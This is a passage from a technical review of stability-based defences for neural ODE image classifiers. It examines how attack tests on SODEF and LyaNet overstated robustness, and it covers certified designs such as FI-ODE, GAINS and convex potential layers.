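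That conclusion holds at most for the linear network. A linear ODE multiplies every starting state by the same matrix, so its effect on the gradient is also the same for every image. The result for the linear network can't invalidate the 34% measured on the nonlinear network.

The same experiment separates the final layer's contribution from the ODE's. Under direct PGD, the substitute with a trainable final layer scored 2.6% and the one with fixed class vectors scored 20.5%. Adding the linear ODE raised the second score to 29.2%. Fixing the class vectors therefore produced two thirds of the apparent improvement, and the ODE produced the rest.

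### Why transferred AutoAttack images were mostly clean

Kang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on TRADES, fed the resulting images to SODEF and measured 61.94% accuracy. Running AutoAttack directly on SODEF had left 57.76%, so the white-box attack looked stronger than the transfer attack, as it should be.

Croce and colleagues found the flaw in this test. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if the attack fails, so most images it returns for a robust network are clean.

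According to the repository's figures, TRADES misclassified 14.52% of the clean images, and AutoAttack failed on another 53.69%. About 68% of the "attacked" images were therefore unchanged, and only about 32% were perturbed.

SODEF's predictions on the unaltered images can't have changed, so the whole fall in accuracy from 85.18% to 61.94% came from the altered ones. These made up 32% of the test set, so a loss of 23.24 points means that at least 73% of them fooled SODEF. The attack transferred well, but the overall accuracy understated this because most of the test images were unaltered.

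A second problem with using AutoAttack in this way is that it does nothing to make the error more confident once TRADES misclassifies an image. The altered image may lie only just across TRADES's decision boundary, so SODEF may still classify it correctly if its boundary is slightly different.

### The retest by Croce and colleagues

Croce and colleagues used the original SODEF code and the published weights, with T = 5. They corrected the transfer test by running APGD on the static TRADES model for every clean image and keeping the perturbed image with a high loss, even if it did not fool TRADES. An image that narrowly fails to fool TRADES can still fool SODEF, but AutoAttack's default output would have left it out.

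They ran APGD for 100 iterations with each of three losses: cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner margin, and a scaled margin aimed at each of three wrong classes. They counted an attack on an image as successful if SODEF misclassified any of the resulting versions. The table shows accuracy on the same kind of test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Limit | TRADES, direct AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
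|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| l2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

With AutoAttack's default outputs, Croce and colleagues got nearly the same l-infinity result as the repository, 60.9% against 61.94%. Changing which images they transferred lowered accuracy by almost 9 points under both the l-infinity and l2 limits. That removed SODEF's entire advantage, including the large l2 gain that the Square results had given no reason to doubt.

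SODEF now scored slightly below TRADES, the network it was supposed to improve. The differences of 1.7 and 0.9 points amount to 17 and 9 images, too few to show firmly that SODEF did harm. But the comparison favours SODEF, because TRADES faced a white-box attack on its own weights while SODEF faced only images computed on a different classifier. Combining the transferred images with direct attacks could have lowered SODEF's score further, but not raised it.

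The same AutoAttack default had distorted tests of other defences. For two methods that modify each image before classifying it, Croce and colleagues found that transferring AutoAttack's outputs gave accuracies about 3 points higher than transferring images chosen to maximise the loss. They advise testers to transfer unsuccessful perturbations too, and to use black-box attacks to check that a defence improves on its static model. SODEF also took about twice as long as the static model to classify an image.

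### The RobustBench entry

Kang and colleagues also attached SODEF to a much larger adversarially trained network, a WideResNet-70-16. The static model classified 92.23% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when clean and 66.56% under attack. Adding SODEF raised clean accuracy to 93.73% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 71.28%. They again transferred AutoAttack's outputs from the static model, and SODEF classified 73.38% of them correctly. By the same arithmetic as before, only about a quarter of those images contained a perturbation, and SODEF misclassified at least 79% of that quarter.

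When Croce and colleagues transferred loss-maximising APGD images from the static model, SODEF's accuracy fell to 65.02%. It fell to 64.20% when they counted an image as safe only if SODEF withstood both this attack and direct AutoAttack, so each attack fooled SODEF on some images that the other missed. The combined accuracy was 2.4 points below the static model's. This result is more reliable than the one with TRADES because accuracies with two decimal places require a test on more than 1,000 images.

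RobustBench lists SODEF's accuracy as 71.28% under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy as 64.20%, and ranks it by the second figure. In April 2026, SODEF was in sixteenth place and its static model was in eleventh. SODEF would have been in fourth place if its robust accuracy had remained at 71.28%.

The top leaderboard entry at that time was a WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It has no ODE layer, yet it is more than 9 points more robust than SODEF and about as accurate on clean images. No later leaderboard figures seem to be available.

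Other defences on the leaderboard have also lost accuracy to adapted attacks, though usually less than SODEF did. MeanSparse, which ranks second, adds an operation that removes small variations from the features of an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first, but APGD with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%. SODEF lost 7.08 points, more than three times as much.

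### The missing test on CIFAR-100

Croce and colleagues chose the TRADES version of SODEF because its weights were available online. Their retest doesn't cover the networks with normally trained extractors, including the ones that scored 79.10% on CIFAR-100 and 82.81% on CIFAR-10. In those networks, the ODE would have to supply nearly all the robustness.

Two later papers report figures for SODEF, but neither tests this claim. Li, Zou and Liu (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System*, compare SODEF with a design that applies a time-dependent ODE directly to the image. They write that they re-implemented the earlier methods, but they probably copied the SODEF figures. Their four SODEF results under FGSM and PGD match the original ones to the second decimal place, even though they give the CIFAR-10 perturbation limit as 0.031 instead of 0.1. They did not use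 CIFAR-100 or AutoAttack.

Luo and colleagues retrained SODEF with a smaller extractor and T = 1. Under ten steps of APGD at l-infinity 8/255, it scored 55.42% on CIFAR-10 and 19.47% on CIFAR-100. An ordinary residual network scored 50.43% and 19.52% in the same test. The attack was evidently too weak to measure robustness, since the normally trained network on RobustBench scores 0.0% at this limit.

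Its other results support the same conclusion. Doubling the perturbation limit to 16/255 lowered SODEF's CIFAR-10 accuracy under APGD by only 0.24 percentage points. Single-step FGSM reduced accuracy to 47.54%, while PGD reduced it only to 57.36%. Jitter, another gradient-based attack, reduced it to 29.95%. Luo and colleagues did not include SODEF in their separate comparison under AutoAttack.

A transfer attack from the same network at a shorter integration time could settle the matter. The attack would compute APGD images on the CIFAR-100 network that scored 79.10%, with its ODE run only to T = 5, where the gradients are more likely to be useful. The network would then classify those images at T = 10 with the same weights. As in the retest with TRADES, the attack should maximise the loss for every image and keep the unsuccessful perturbations.

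SODEF could plausibly pass. Suppose the state follows dz/dt = z - z³, and the classifier chooses the right class if z(T) is above 0.5. If an attack moves the starting state to 0.1, the state reaches only about 0.26 by T = 1, and the classifier is wrong. By T = 5 the state has almost reached the equilibrium at 1, and the classifier is right. But if the attack moves the starting state to -0.1, the state flows to -1, and the classifier stays wrong however large T is.

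Since SODEF's f doesn't depend on time, its basins are the same at every T. Images that push the state into the wrong basin at T = 5 should remain misclassified at T = 10 if each basin corresponds to one class. If accuracy on the transferred images fell close to the 4.87% measured at T = 5, the 79.10% would be an artefact of failed attacks.

High accuracy would be encouraging but less conclusive than low accuracy, because the attack might have found only errors that extra integration time corrects. A tester could then repeat the attack from T = 6 or 7, transfer images made against the extractor with an ordinary final layer, and give the Square attack more queries and restarts.

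## LyaNet: using the classification loss as a Lyapunov function

SODEF's penalties encourage stability around each image's features, but they don't tie that stability to the right class. Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, used the classification loss itself as the Lyapunov function, so a trajectory counts as stable only if it moves towards the correct answer. They proved that if their training condition holds everywhere, an attack can raise the loss by only a limited amount. On CIFAR-10, LyaNet kept 41% accuracy under an attack, compared with 24% for the same architecture trained normally. Later papers that used LyaNet as a baseline found much smaller gains under the same kind of attack, and its accuracy fell to 4% under AutoAttack with a larger perturbation limit.

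### An equation that depends on the image

In SONet, CH-NODE and SODEF, the image determines the starting state z(0), and every image then follows the same equation. In LyaNet, every trajectory starts at z(0) = 0, and the image x is part of the equation:

dz/dt = f(z, x, t).

ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, processes the image and sets the parameters of f. The state has one entry per class, and the integration time T is 1. A final layer, the same for all images, turns the state into class probabilities.

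An attacker who changes the image therefore changes the differential equation, not its starting point. A one-dimensional example shows why this matters. If z(0) = x and dz/dt = -z, a disturbance of 0.1 in x shrinks to 0.0007 by T = 5. If the state instead starts at 0 and follows dz/dt = x - z, then z(T) = x(1 - exp(-T)), and the same disturbance shifts the final state by 0.063 at T = 1 and 0.099 at T = 5.

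Both equations are equally stable, but the second has its stable equilibrium at z = x. The attacker has therefore moved the equilibrium, and integrating for longer only brings the state closer to the wrong point. The earlier results on contraction and basins compare two starting states under one equation. LyaNet instead needs a bound on how far a change in the equation can move the solution.

### The training condition

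Let V(z) = -log p(z) be the usual cross-entropy loss, where p(z) is the probability that the final layer gives to the correct class at state z. V is close to 0 when p is close to 1, log 2 ≈ 0.69 when p is one half, and log 10 ≈ 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely.

Normal training lowers V only at the final time and leaves the rest of the trajectory free. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues want V to fall at a chosen rate κ at every state and time:

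dV/dt ≤ -κV, which implies V(T) ≤ V(0) exp(-κT).

If the ten classes start out equally likely and κ = 1, the loss at T = 1 is at most 0.85, so the correct class has a probability of at least 43%. With κ = 3, the probability is at least 89%.

By the chain rule, dV/dt is the dot product of ∇V and f. The training loss penalises any shortfall:

max(0, ∇V(z) · f(z, x, t) + κV(z)).

For example, if V is 2 at some state and κ = 1, the loss has to fall at a rate of at least 2 there. A rate of 2.5 incurs no penalty, and a rate of 1.5 incurs a penalty of 0.5.

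V doesn't strictly meet the usual definition of a Lyapunov function, because -log p doesn't reach zero at any finite state. For the proofs, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues subtract a tiny constant from the loss and replace negative values with zero. In practice, the state can keep changing after the prediction stabilises. With two classes and a large gap m between their scores, V is about exp(-m), so V decays exponentially at rate κ when m grows linearly at rate κ.

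The condition also uses the correct label, which is available only in training. On a new image, f has to infer the class from x. If it infers the wrong class, the state may move just as quickly to a confident wrong answer.

### Two ways to train

The first algorithm uses Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates an average from random samples. For each training image, it draws many random states z and times t, computes the penalty at each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. It never follows a trajectory, so it can process the samples in parallel and needs no ODE solver during training, though classifying an image still requires one. For a state with 100 entries, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues found 500 samples per image sufficient.

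The samples have to cover the states that trajectories visit. The basic method draws them from a cube whose corners are at (±s, ..., ±s). It sets s so that the loss is exp(-κ) at the corner where the correct class scores s and every other class scores -s. With ten classes and κ = 1, s is about 1.5.

Sampling uniformly from a cube works poorly in high dimensions because most points land far from the origin, where every trajectory starts. In 100 dimensions, a random point in a cube of half-width s is typically almost 6s from the origin. For larger states, the algorithm therefore picks a distance from the origin, uniformly up to a maximum, and then a random direction, which puts many more samples near the origin.

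The second algorithm, path-integral training, is for states with hundreds of thousands of entries, where random samples would almost never land near a real trajectory. It solves the equation for each training image, divides the time from 0 to 1 into equal segments, and penalises

max(0, V(end of segment) - (1 - κ)V(start of segment)).

Here κ is the fraction by which the loss must fall in each segment, so κ = 0.1 requires a 10% fall.

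This version checks only the trajectories of clean training images. Luo, Zou and colleagues (2024) point out in *FxTS-Net* that, with any such scheme, a small change to the input may push the trajectory into states that training never covered. Their design, which requires convergence by a fixed time, randomly disturbs the extracted features during training to reach some of those states.

### The robustness theorem

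Suppose the training condition holds for a clean image x at every state. An attacker adds a perturbation d that changes each pixel by at most ε. At any given state, this changes dV/dt by

∇V · (f(z, x + d, t) - f(z, x, t)).

Let L be the largest change in dV/dt per unit of change in the image. It is at most the steepest slope of V multiplied by the steepest slope of f with respect to x. Along the attacked trajectory, the loss then satisfies

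dV/dt ≤ -κV + Lε.

To see how large V can become, compare it with a number g that starts at the same value and follows the equation dg/dt = -κg + Lε exactly. V can't overtake g, because whenever the two are equal, V rises no faster than g. This step is called the comparison lemma. The attack doesn't change V(0), since every trajectory starts at the same state. Solving for g gives

V(1) ≤ exp(-κ)V(0) + (Lε/κ)(1 - exp(-κ)).

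The first term is the limit on the clean image's loss, and the second is the most that the attack can add. Let δ be an upper limit on the first term. If V(1) is below log 2, the correct class has more than half of the probability and must win. The theorem therefore guarantees a correct prediction if

δ ≤ log 2 - (Lε/κ)(1 - exp(-κ)).

At exact equality, two classes could tie. The condition is stricter than necessary, because with ten classes the correct class can have the highest probability even if that probability is well below one half.

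With κ = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the right-hand side is about 0.693 - 0.0198L, so L can be at most about 30. The whole attack may therefore change dV/dt by no more than 0.94.

These numbers can't apply to every class, however. With κ = 1, δ = 0.1 requires V(0) to be at most 0.27, so the correct class must start with a probability of at least 76%. All images share the same starting state, so at most one class can meet this requirement. If the ten classes start with equal probability, δ = 0.1 requires κ to be about 3.14, and the limit on L rises to 62.

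The limit on L also depends on the choice of norm. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 55ε, so the limit of 30 becomes about 0.54 if L is measured per unit of Euclidean length. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues call the choice of norm arbitrary because all norms are equivalent up to a constant factor, but here that factor is large.

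### Why faster convergence may not help

A larger κ does not necessarily shrink the attack's contribution to the theorem's bound, Lε/κ, because L tends to grow with κ. For example, multiplying f by 2 makes the loss fall twice as fast but also doubles the effect of any change in the image, so Lε/κ stays the same. In the one-dimensional example, speeding up the equation to dz/dt = κ(x - z) makes the state approach the equilibrium faster, but the attacker still moves that equilibrium by the full 0.1.

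L also has a minimum value, which the following calculation (not from the LyaNet paper) gives for two classes. Suppose two images belong to different classes, and let D be the largest difference between their corresponding pixels. At a state where both classes have probability one half, both losses are log 2.

- For the first image, the loss for class 1 must fall at a rate of at least κ log 2.
- For the second image, the loss for class 2 must fall at that rate. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the loss for class 1 rises equally fast.

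Replacing the first image with the second therefore changes dV/dt by at least 2κ log 2, so L must be at least (2κ log 2)/D. If trajectories also start at such a state, δ = exp(-κ) log 2, and the theorem simplifies to ε ≤ (κ log 2)/L. Substituting the smallest possible L gives ε ≤ D/2.

The rate κ has cancelled out, so the theorem can't guarantee safety beyond half the distance to the nearest image of the other class, however fast the dynamics converge. The guarantee can get close to that limit only if f changes gradually between the two images. LyaNet's training doesn't encourage this, because its penalty is computed on each clean image separately and doesn't limit L.

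### A premise that nobody checked on test images

The theorem applies to a test image only if the training condition holds at every state the attacked trajectory could reach. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues show that a training loss of exactly zero gives exponential convergence on the training examples. They leave new images and losses slightly above zero to future work.

Random samples can't establish the condition either. Cutting a 100-dimensional cube in half along every axis produces about 10³⁰ smaller cubes, and 500 samples can land in at most 500 of them. LyaNet also misclassified 17% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, so the theorem can't apply to those.

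Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues don't report L for their trained networks. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) later verified a related condition in *FI-ODE*, but they could not certify any CIFAR-10 test image for a LyaNet variant trained without a limit on L.

There is some direct evidence that training changed the dynamics as intended. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues stopped the solver early on 512 CIFAR-100 test images and found that the loss fell much sooner in networks trained with either algorithm than in normally trained ones. But they used only clean, correctly classified images, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to the loss under attack.

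### Reported results

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested Monte Carlo training on the neural ODE described above. They tested path-integral training on a continuous-in-depth network, a residual network that treats its layers as steps of an ODE and has a much larger state. The accuracies in the table are converted from their error rates. The l2 limit was 127/255, or about 0.5.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 |
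|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | ResNet18 | 91.83% | 15.45% | 66.31% |
| FashionMNIST | Neural ODE, normal training | 91.34% | 22.10% | 70.15% |
| FashionMNIST | Neural ODE, LyaNet | 92.10% | 53.67% | 74.86% |
| FashionMNIST | Continuous-in-depth, normal training | 92.33% | 8.15% | 54.13% |
| FashionMNIST | Continuous-in-depth, LyaNet | 92.82% | 6.04% | 53.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 80.27% | 23.56% | 59.94% |
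| CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE, normal training | 81.50% | 24.30% | 61.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE, LyaNet | 82.78% | 41.03% | 61.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Continuous-in-depth, normal training | 86.88% | 11.21% | 58.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | Continuous-in-depth, LyaNet | 87.01% | 8.97% | 60.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 58.93% | 8.92% | 16.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | Neural ODE, normal training | 58.43% | 7.23% | 18.30% |
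| CIFAR-100 | Neural ODE, LyaNet | 58.93% | 8.92% | 18.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | Continuous-in-depth, normal training | 64.04% | 2.88% | 19.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Continuous-in-depth, LyaNet | 64.19% | 2.23% | 21.32% |

Monte Carlo training raised accuracy under the l-infinity attack by 32 points on FashionMNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, without lowering clean accuracy. Under the l2 attack, it raised accuracy by 5 points on FashionMNIST and less than 1 on CIFAR-10.

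On CIFAR-100, the l-infinity gain was under 2 points. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the state having 100 entries instead of 10. The figure may be wrong, since the CIFAR-100 rows for LyaNet and ResNet18 list the same clean and l-infinity accuracies, which suggests a copying error.

Path-integral training slightly lowered l-infinity accuracy on all three datasets. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the time segments were too coarse to preserve the continuous condition. Training only along clean trajectories could be another reason.

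### How strong was the attack?

The attack, PGD with 10 steps of 2/255, left the ordinary ResNet18 with 23.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the normally trained network on RobustBench has 0.0% robust accuracy at the same perturbation limit. PGD therefore probably missed adversarial examples for nearly a quarter of the test images on the simplest network in the comparison, which is a larger gap than LyaNet's 17-point gain.

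Adversarial training probably doesn't explain the high figure. The table's caption ambiguously describes the robustness results as "trained with PGD", but the text describes LyaNet as more robust "despite not being explicitly trained to handle adversarial attacks". The caption probably means that PGD was used to test the models, not to train them.

The l2 attack may have been weaker still. The paper gives only one step size, 2/255. If the l2 attack also used it, ten steps of that length could move an image at most 0.08 from where the attack started, about a sixth of the permitted 0.5. All the networks could then look similar because the attack hardly tested them.

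A ResNet18 has no ODE solver, so the solver can't explain why PGD did badly on it. For LyaNet, the solver may have weakened PGD further, since Huang and colleagues had linked adaptive solvers to PGD failures in SONet. An attack's strength also depends on how it computes gradients through the ODE. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) tested a defence that cleans images by solving an ODE, and found robust accuracy 34.51% lower when the attack used ordinary backpropagation than when it used the adjoint method. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues don't specify which method their attack used.

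### Later tests

Luo and colleagues retrained LyaNet as a baseline for two of their own designs, FxTS-Net in 2024 and Zubov-Net in 2025. The table compares accuracy results from all three papers on CIFAR-10 at l-infinity 8/255.

| Year of test | Network | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ResNet18 | – | 23.56% | – |
| 2022 | Neural ODE | – | 24.30% | – |
| 2022 | LyaNet | – | 41.03% | – |
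| 2024 | ResNet18 | 50.61% | 62.42% | 59.07% |
| 2024 | Neural ODE | 50.14% | 61.80% | 57.99% |
| 2024 | LyaNet | 55.77% | 61.70% | 58.42% |
| 2025 | ResNet18 | 39.66% | 52.48% | 50.43% |
| 2025 | Neural ODE | 40.95% | 52.79% | 50.01% |
| 2025 | LyaNet | 49.30% | 55.23% | 53.08% |

LyaNet's 17-point advantage over an ordinary neural ODE under PGD disappeared in the 2024 test and fell to 2.4 points in the 2025 test. In those tests, its advantage under FGSM was larger, at 6 and 8 points.

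Neither retest measures robustness well. The 2025 retest used the same attacks that were too weak to measure SODEF's robustness. The 2024 attacks were also too weak. The ordinary ResNet18 kept about three quarters of its accuracy under PGD, and FGSM was stronger than PGD on every network.

Luo and colleagues built both sets of experiments on the public LyaNet code. All three papers report implausibly high accuracy under attack for a normally trained ResNet18, so the shared code may contain a flaw that weakens attacks. No one seems to have investigated this.

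The strongest published test of LyaNet is a separate comparison in the Zubov-Net paper, on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity perturbation limit of 16/255. Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack, Square Attack and VNI, a transfer attack that computes its adversarial images on an ordinary neural ODE and a ResNet18. The table compares these results with those of the white-box attacks at the same limit.

| Attack on LyaNet at 16/255 | Accuracy |
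|---|---|
| None | 88.34% |
| PGD | 55.16% |
| APGD, 10 steps | 52.37% |
| VNI (transfer) | 22.87% |
| Square (black-box) | 16.15% |
| AutoAttack | 4.32% |

Accuracy was 32 points lower under the transfer attack than under white-box PGD, even though the transfer attack never used LyaNet's gradients. Square Attack lowered accuracy further, and AutoAttack fooled the network on nearly every image. At least nine tenths of the accuracy measured under PGD therefore did not reflect real robustness.

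The 16/255 limit is twice the usual 8/255, so LyaNet's robust accuracy could be higher than 4.32% at the usual limit. Some robustness is still possible at 16/255, since three adversarially trained networks kept between 12% and 25% accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary ResNet18 or neural ODE, so it can't show whether LyaNet's training added any robustness.

Running AutoAttack at 8/255 on LyaNet and on the same architecture with normal training would help answer that question. An attacker could also avoid the solver, because the image affects the state through f. The attack would sample states and times, as Monte Carlo training does, and change the image to make dV/dt as large as possible on average. The gradients would pass through f but not through the solver, so adaptive step sizes and trajectory length could not disturb them. The tester would then run the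 full network on the resulting images to see how many it misclassifies.

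## Certified designs: forward invariance and layers that never expand distances

Testing a network such as LyaNet against attacks can't prove that it is robust, but stability theory offers two ways to certify robustness. One is to show that the state can't leave the region of the correct class, even under attack. The other is to build the whole classifier from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs.

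### A region that no trajectory leaves

Huang and colleagues, a different group from the designers of SONet, extended LyaNet to create FI-ODE. They designed it mainly for controllers, such as one that keeps a Segway upright, but also applied it to image classification.

A set of states is forward invariant if a trajectory that enters it never leaves. A trajectory can only leave by crossing the set's boundary, so to prove invariance it is enough to show that the motion at every boundary state points inwards.

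Like LyaNet, FI-ODE feeds the image x into the equation dz/dt = f(z, x) and starts every trajectory from the same state. The state z is a list of class probabilities, so its entries are non-negative and add up to 1. The largest entry gives the prediction. To keep the state valid, FI-ODE replaces the network's raw output with the nearest velocity whose entries add up to zero and which doesn't push any entry of z below zero.

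For an image of class y, the Lyapunov function is

V(z) = 1 - (z_y - largest other entry of z).

If the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up has 0.3, V is 0.7. V is 0 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, below 1 whenever the prediction is right, and exactly 1 when the correct class ties for the highest probability. The set where V ≤ 1 is therefore the region of the correct class, and V = 1 is its decision boundary.

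With ten classes, every trajectory starts with all entries at 0.1, a point on the boundary of all ten regions. If V decreases everywhere on the boundary of the correct region, the trajectory enters that region immediately and stays there, whatever the integration time.

An attack of length at most ε can change dV/dt by at most ε L_V L_f, where L_V and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of V and of f with respect to the image. The region therefore remains forward invariant under attack if

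dV/dt ≤ -ε L_V L_f at every boundary state

for the clean image. Huang and colleagues use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, to keep L_f at 1. L_V is √2, because V depends on the difference between two entries. For ε = 0.141, V must fall at a rate of at least 0.2 on the boundary.

Unlike LyaNet, FI-ODE needs its condition only on the boundary and fixes L_f in advance.

### Training and checking the boundary

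Training applies LyaNet's penalty to 512 randomly sampled states per image. For the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), the samples come from the full set of valid states. Over the next fifty, they shift gradually into the region of the correct class, so fewer samples fall on states that don't matter for the proof.

Verification replaces the random samples with a regular grid of all boundary states whose entries are multiples of 1/N. Huang and colleagues prove that every boundary state is within 1/N of some grid state in each entry. A second calculation bounds how much dV/dt can change between the two.

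With ten classes and N = 40, a boundary state may be √10/40, or about 0.08, from the nearest grid state. Under the paper's Lipschitz constants, dV/dt can differ by about 0.11 over that distance. At the grid states, dV/dt therefore has to reach -0.31 instead of -0.2, and at N = 20 it would have to reach -0.42.

This allowance strongly affects the results. On CIFAR-10, the method certified no images at N = 20, 27.40% at N = 30 and 33.46% at N = 40. Replacing the Lipschitz estimate with CROWN, a program that calculates tighter bounds on a network's output, raised the last figure to 42.27% but increased the checking time from 2.8 to 240 seconds, apparently per image.

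The grid at N = 40 has 41 million states. With ten classes, the boundary has eight dimensions, so when N is large, doubling it multiplies the number of states by about 2⁸, or 256. With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the boundary has 98 dimensions, which makes a fine grid infeasible.

### What FI-ODE certified

The table gives results for attacks with an l2 limit.

| Dataset | l2 limit | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
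|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

On CIFAR-10, the true robust accuracy lies between 42.27% and 67.45%. However, the perturbation limit of 0.141 is less than a third of the usual 0.5.

Huang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. With the Lipschitz limit but no Lyapunov training, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.81%. Adding LyaNet's training raised it to 41.43%, so the Lyapunov penalty helps when L is limited. Shifting the samples towards the correct region added less than a percentage point.

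The variant without a Lipschitz limit had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 74.81%, even though its certified accuracy was zero. A certified accuracy of zero means only that the method could not prove robustness, so the network may still be fairly robust.

### Verifying an adaptive solver

FI-ODE's proof applies to the exact solution of the equation, but a real classifier uses a solver's approximation. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* presents GAINS, a method that also covers the solver's steps.

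GAINS builds on bound propagation, which tracks a whole range of inputs through a network. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x - 1) and x can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Then 2x - 1 lies between -0.2 and 0.2, and the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2. Repeating this for every neuron gives a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the network classifies every input in the range correctly.

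This calculation doesn't work with an adaptive solver, because even a tiny range of inputs can lead to infinitely many sequences of steps, each of which amounts to a different network.

GAINS therefore gives the solver only three choices after each step: multiply the step size by a fixed factor such as 2, keep it, or divide it by that factor. The number of possible sequences is finite but grows exponentially, from three after one step to nine after two, so GAINS merges all sequences that reach the same time with the same step size. The work then grows only slightly faster than the square of the integration time.

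The researchers trained small networks, each with two convolutional layers and one neural ODE layer, in three ways. The table gives results averaged over three training runs, measured on 1,000 test images with perturbations limited to an l-infinity norm of 0.1.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | normal | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% |
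| MNIST | GAINS | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| FashionMNIST | normal | 88.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | adversarial | 80.9% | 70.2% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | GAINS | 75.1% | 65.7% | 62.5% |

GAINS could certify only networks trained with its own method, which minimises a worst-case loss calculated from the propagated ranges. For those networks, certified accuracy was within about 3 points of accuracy under attack, so both are close to the true robust accuracy, which lies between them. This training lowered clean accuracy by 3 points on MNIST and 13 on FashionMNIST. The paper has no image results beyond these two greyscale datasets.

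### Turning a convex flow into a layer

A designer can avoid the problem of the solver by making each solver step a layer and proving the guarantee for the step itself. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, did this with the equation

dz/dt = -∇φ(z)

where φ is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards in any direction. For two solutions z and z′, half the squared distance between them changes at the rate

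-(z - z′) · (∇φ(z) - ∇φ(z′)).

The slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line, so the dot product is never negative and the distance never grows.

They chose a φ whose gradient is Wᵀσ(Wz + b), with learned W and b. This gives the same non-expansive equation that De Marinis and colleagues later used as a baseline. One Euler step of size 2/‖W‖² turns it into the convex potential layer (CPL):

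new z = z - (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wz + b).

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, and σ is an activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1.

To see why the layer can't expand distances, let v be the gap between two inputs. The difference between their activations is DWv, where D is a diagonal matrix of numbers between 0 and 1. The gap after the layer is therefore

(I - (2/‖W‖²) WᵀDW) v.

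The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets lie between -1 and 1. Because the matrix in brackets is also symmetric, unlike SONet's Jacobian, these bounds mean it can't lengthen any vector.

In one dimension, let W = 3, b = 0 and σ(u) = max(0, u). With a step size of 2/9, the layer maps z to -|z|, which preserves some distances and shrinks others. The inputs 1 and 0.5 become -1 and -0.5 and stay 0.5 apart, while 1 and -1 both become -1. With a step size of 1/3, a positive input z would become -2z, so distances between positive inputs would double.

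The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate value of ‖W‖. Meunier and colleagues estimate it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ until it lines up with the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches ‖W‖ from below, so stopping too early would make the layer's step too large. They run one iteration per training step and 100 before certifying.

### Other ways to keep the step stable

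Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, start from the same convex flow but let the weights grow. When a weight matrix becomes too large for the step size, they divide the step into smaller ones that restore the guarantee. If ‖W‖ = 3 and the whole step has length 1, each smaller step can be at most 2/9, so the layer takes five steps of 0.2. The network becomes deeper during training without adding parameters. They show that the same limit applies to two more accurate solvers, Heun's method and RK4.

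*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) allows some layers to expand distances as long as others shrink them enough to compensate. If distances grow at a rate of at most L for a time s and then shrink at a rate of at least μ for a time t, the combination can't expand them when μt ≥ Ls. For example, contraction at rate 1 for one unit of time offsets growth at rate 2 for half a unit of time.

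Meunier and colleagues also consider adding a term Az with an antisymmetric matrix A, as in the linear version of SONet. The exact solution of dz/dt = Az preserves all distances, but Euler's method increases them. For a plain rotation with a step size of 0.1, each Euler step increases the distance between two points by 0.5%, so after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far apart.

The midpoint rule, which evaluates the velocity at the average of the old and new states, solves this problem. It gives an orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances exactly. Researchers had already arrived at the same orthogonal layers without differential equations.

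### From score margin to safe radius

If no layer expands distances, neither does the whole network, so its Lipschitz constant L is at most 1. Every operation from pixels to class scores must meet this condition, whereas CH-NODE applies it only to the ODE. Meunier and colleagues therefore also use non-expansive operations to change the size of the state, such as padding it with zeros or discarding entries.

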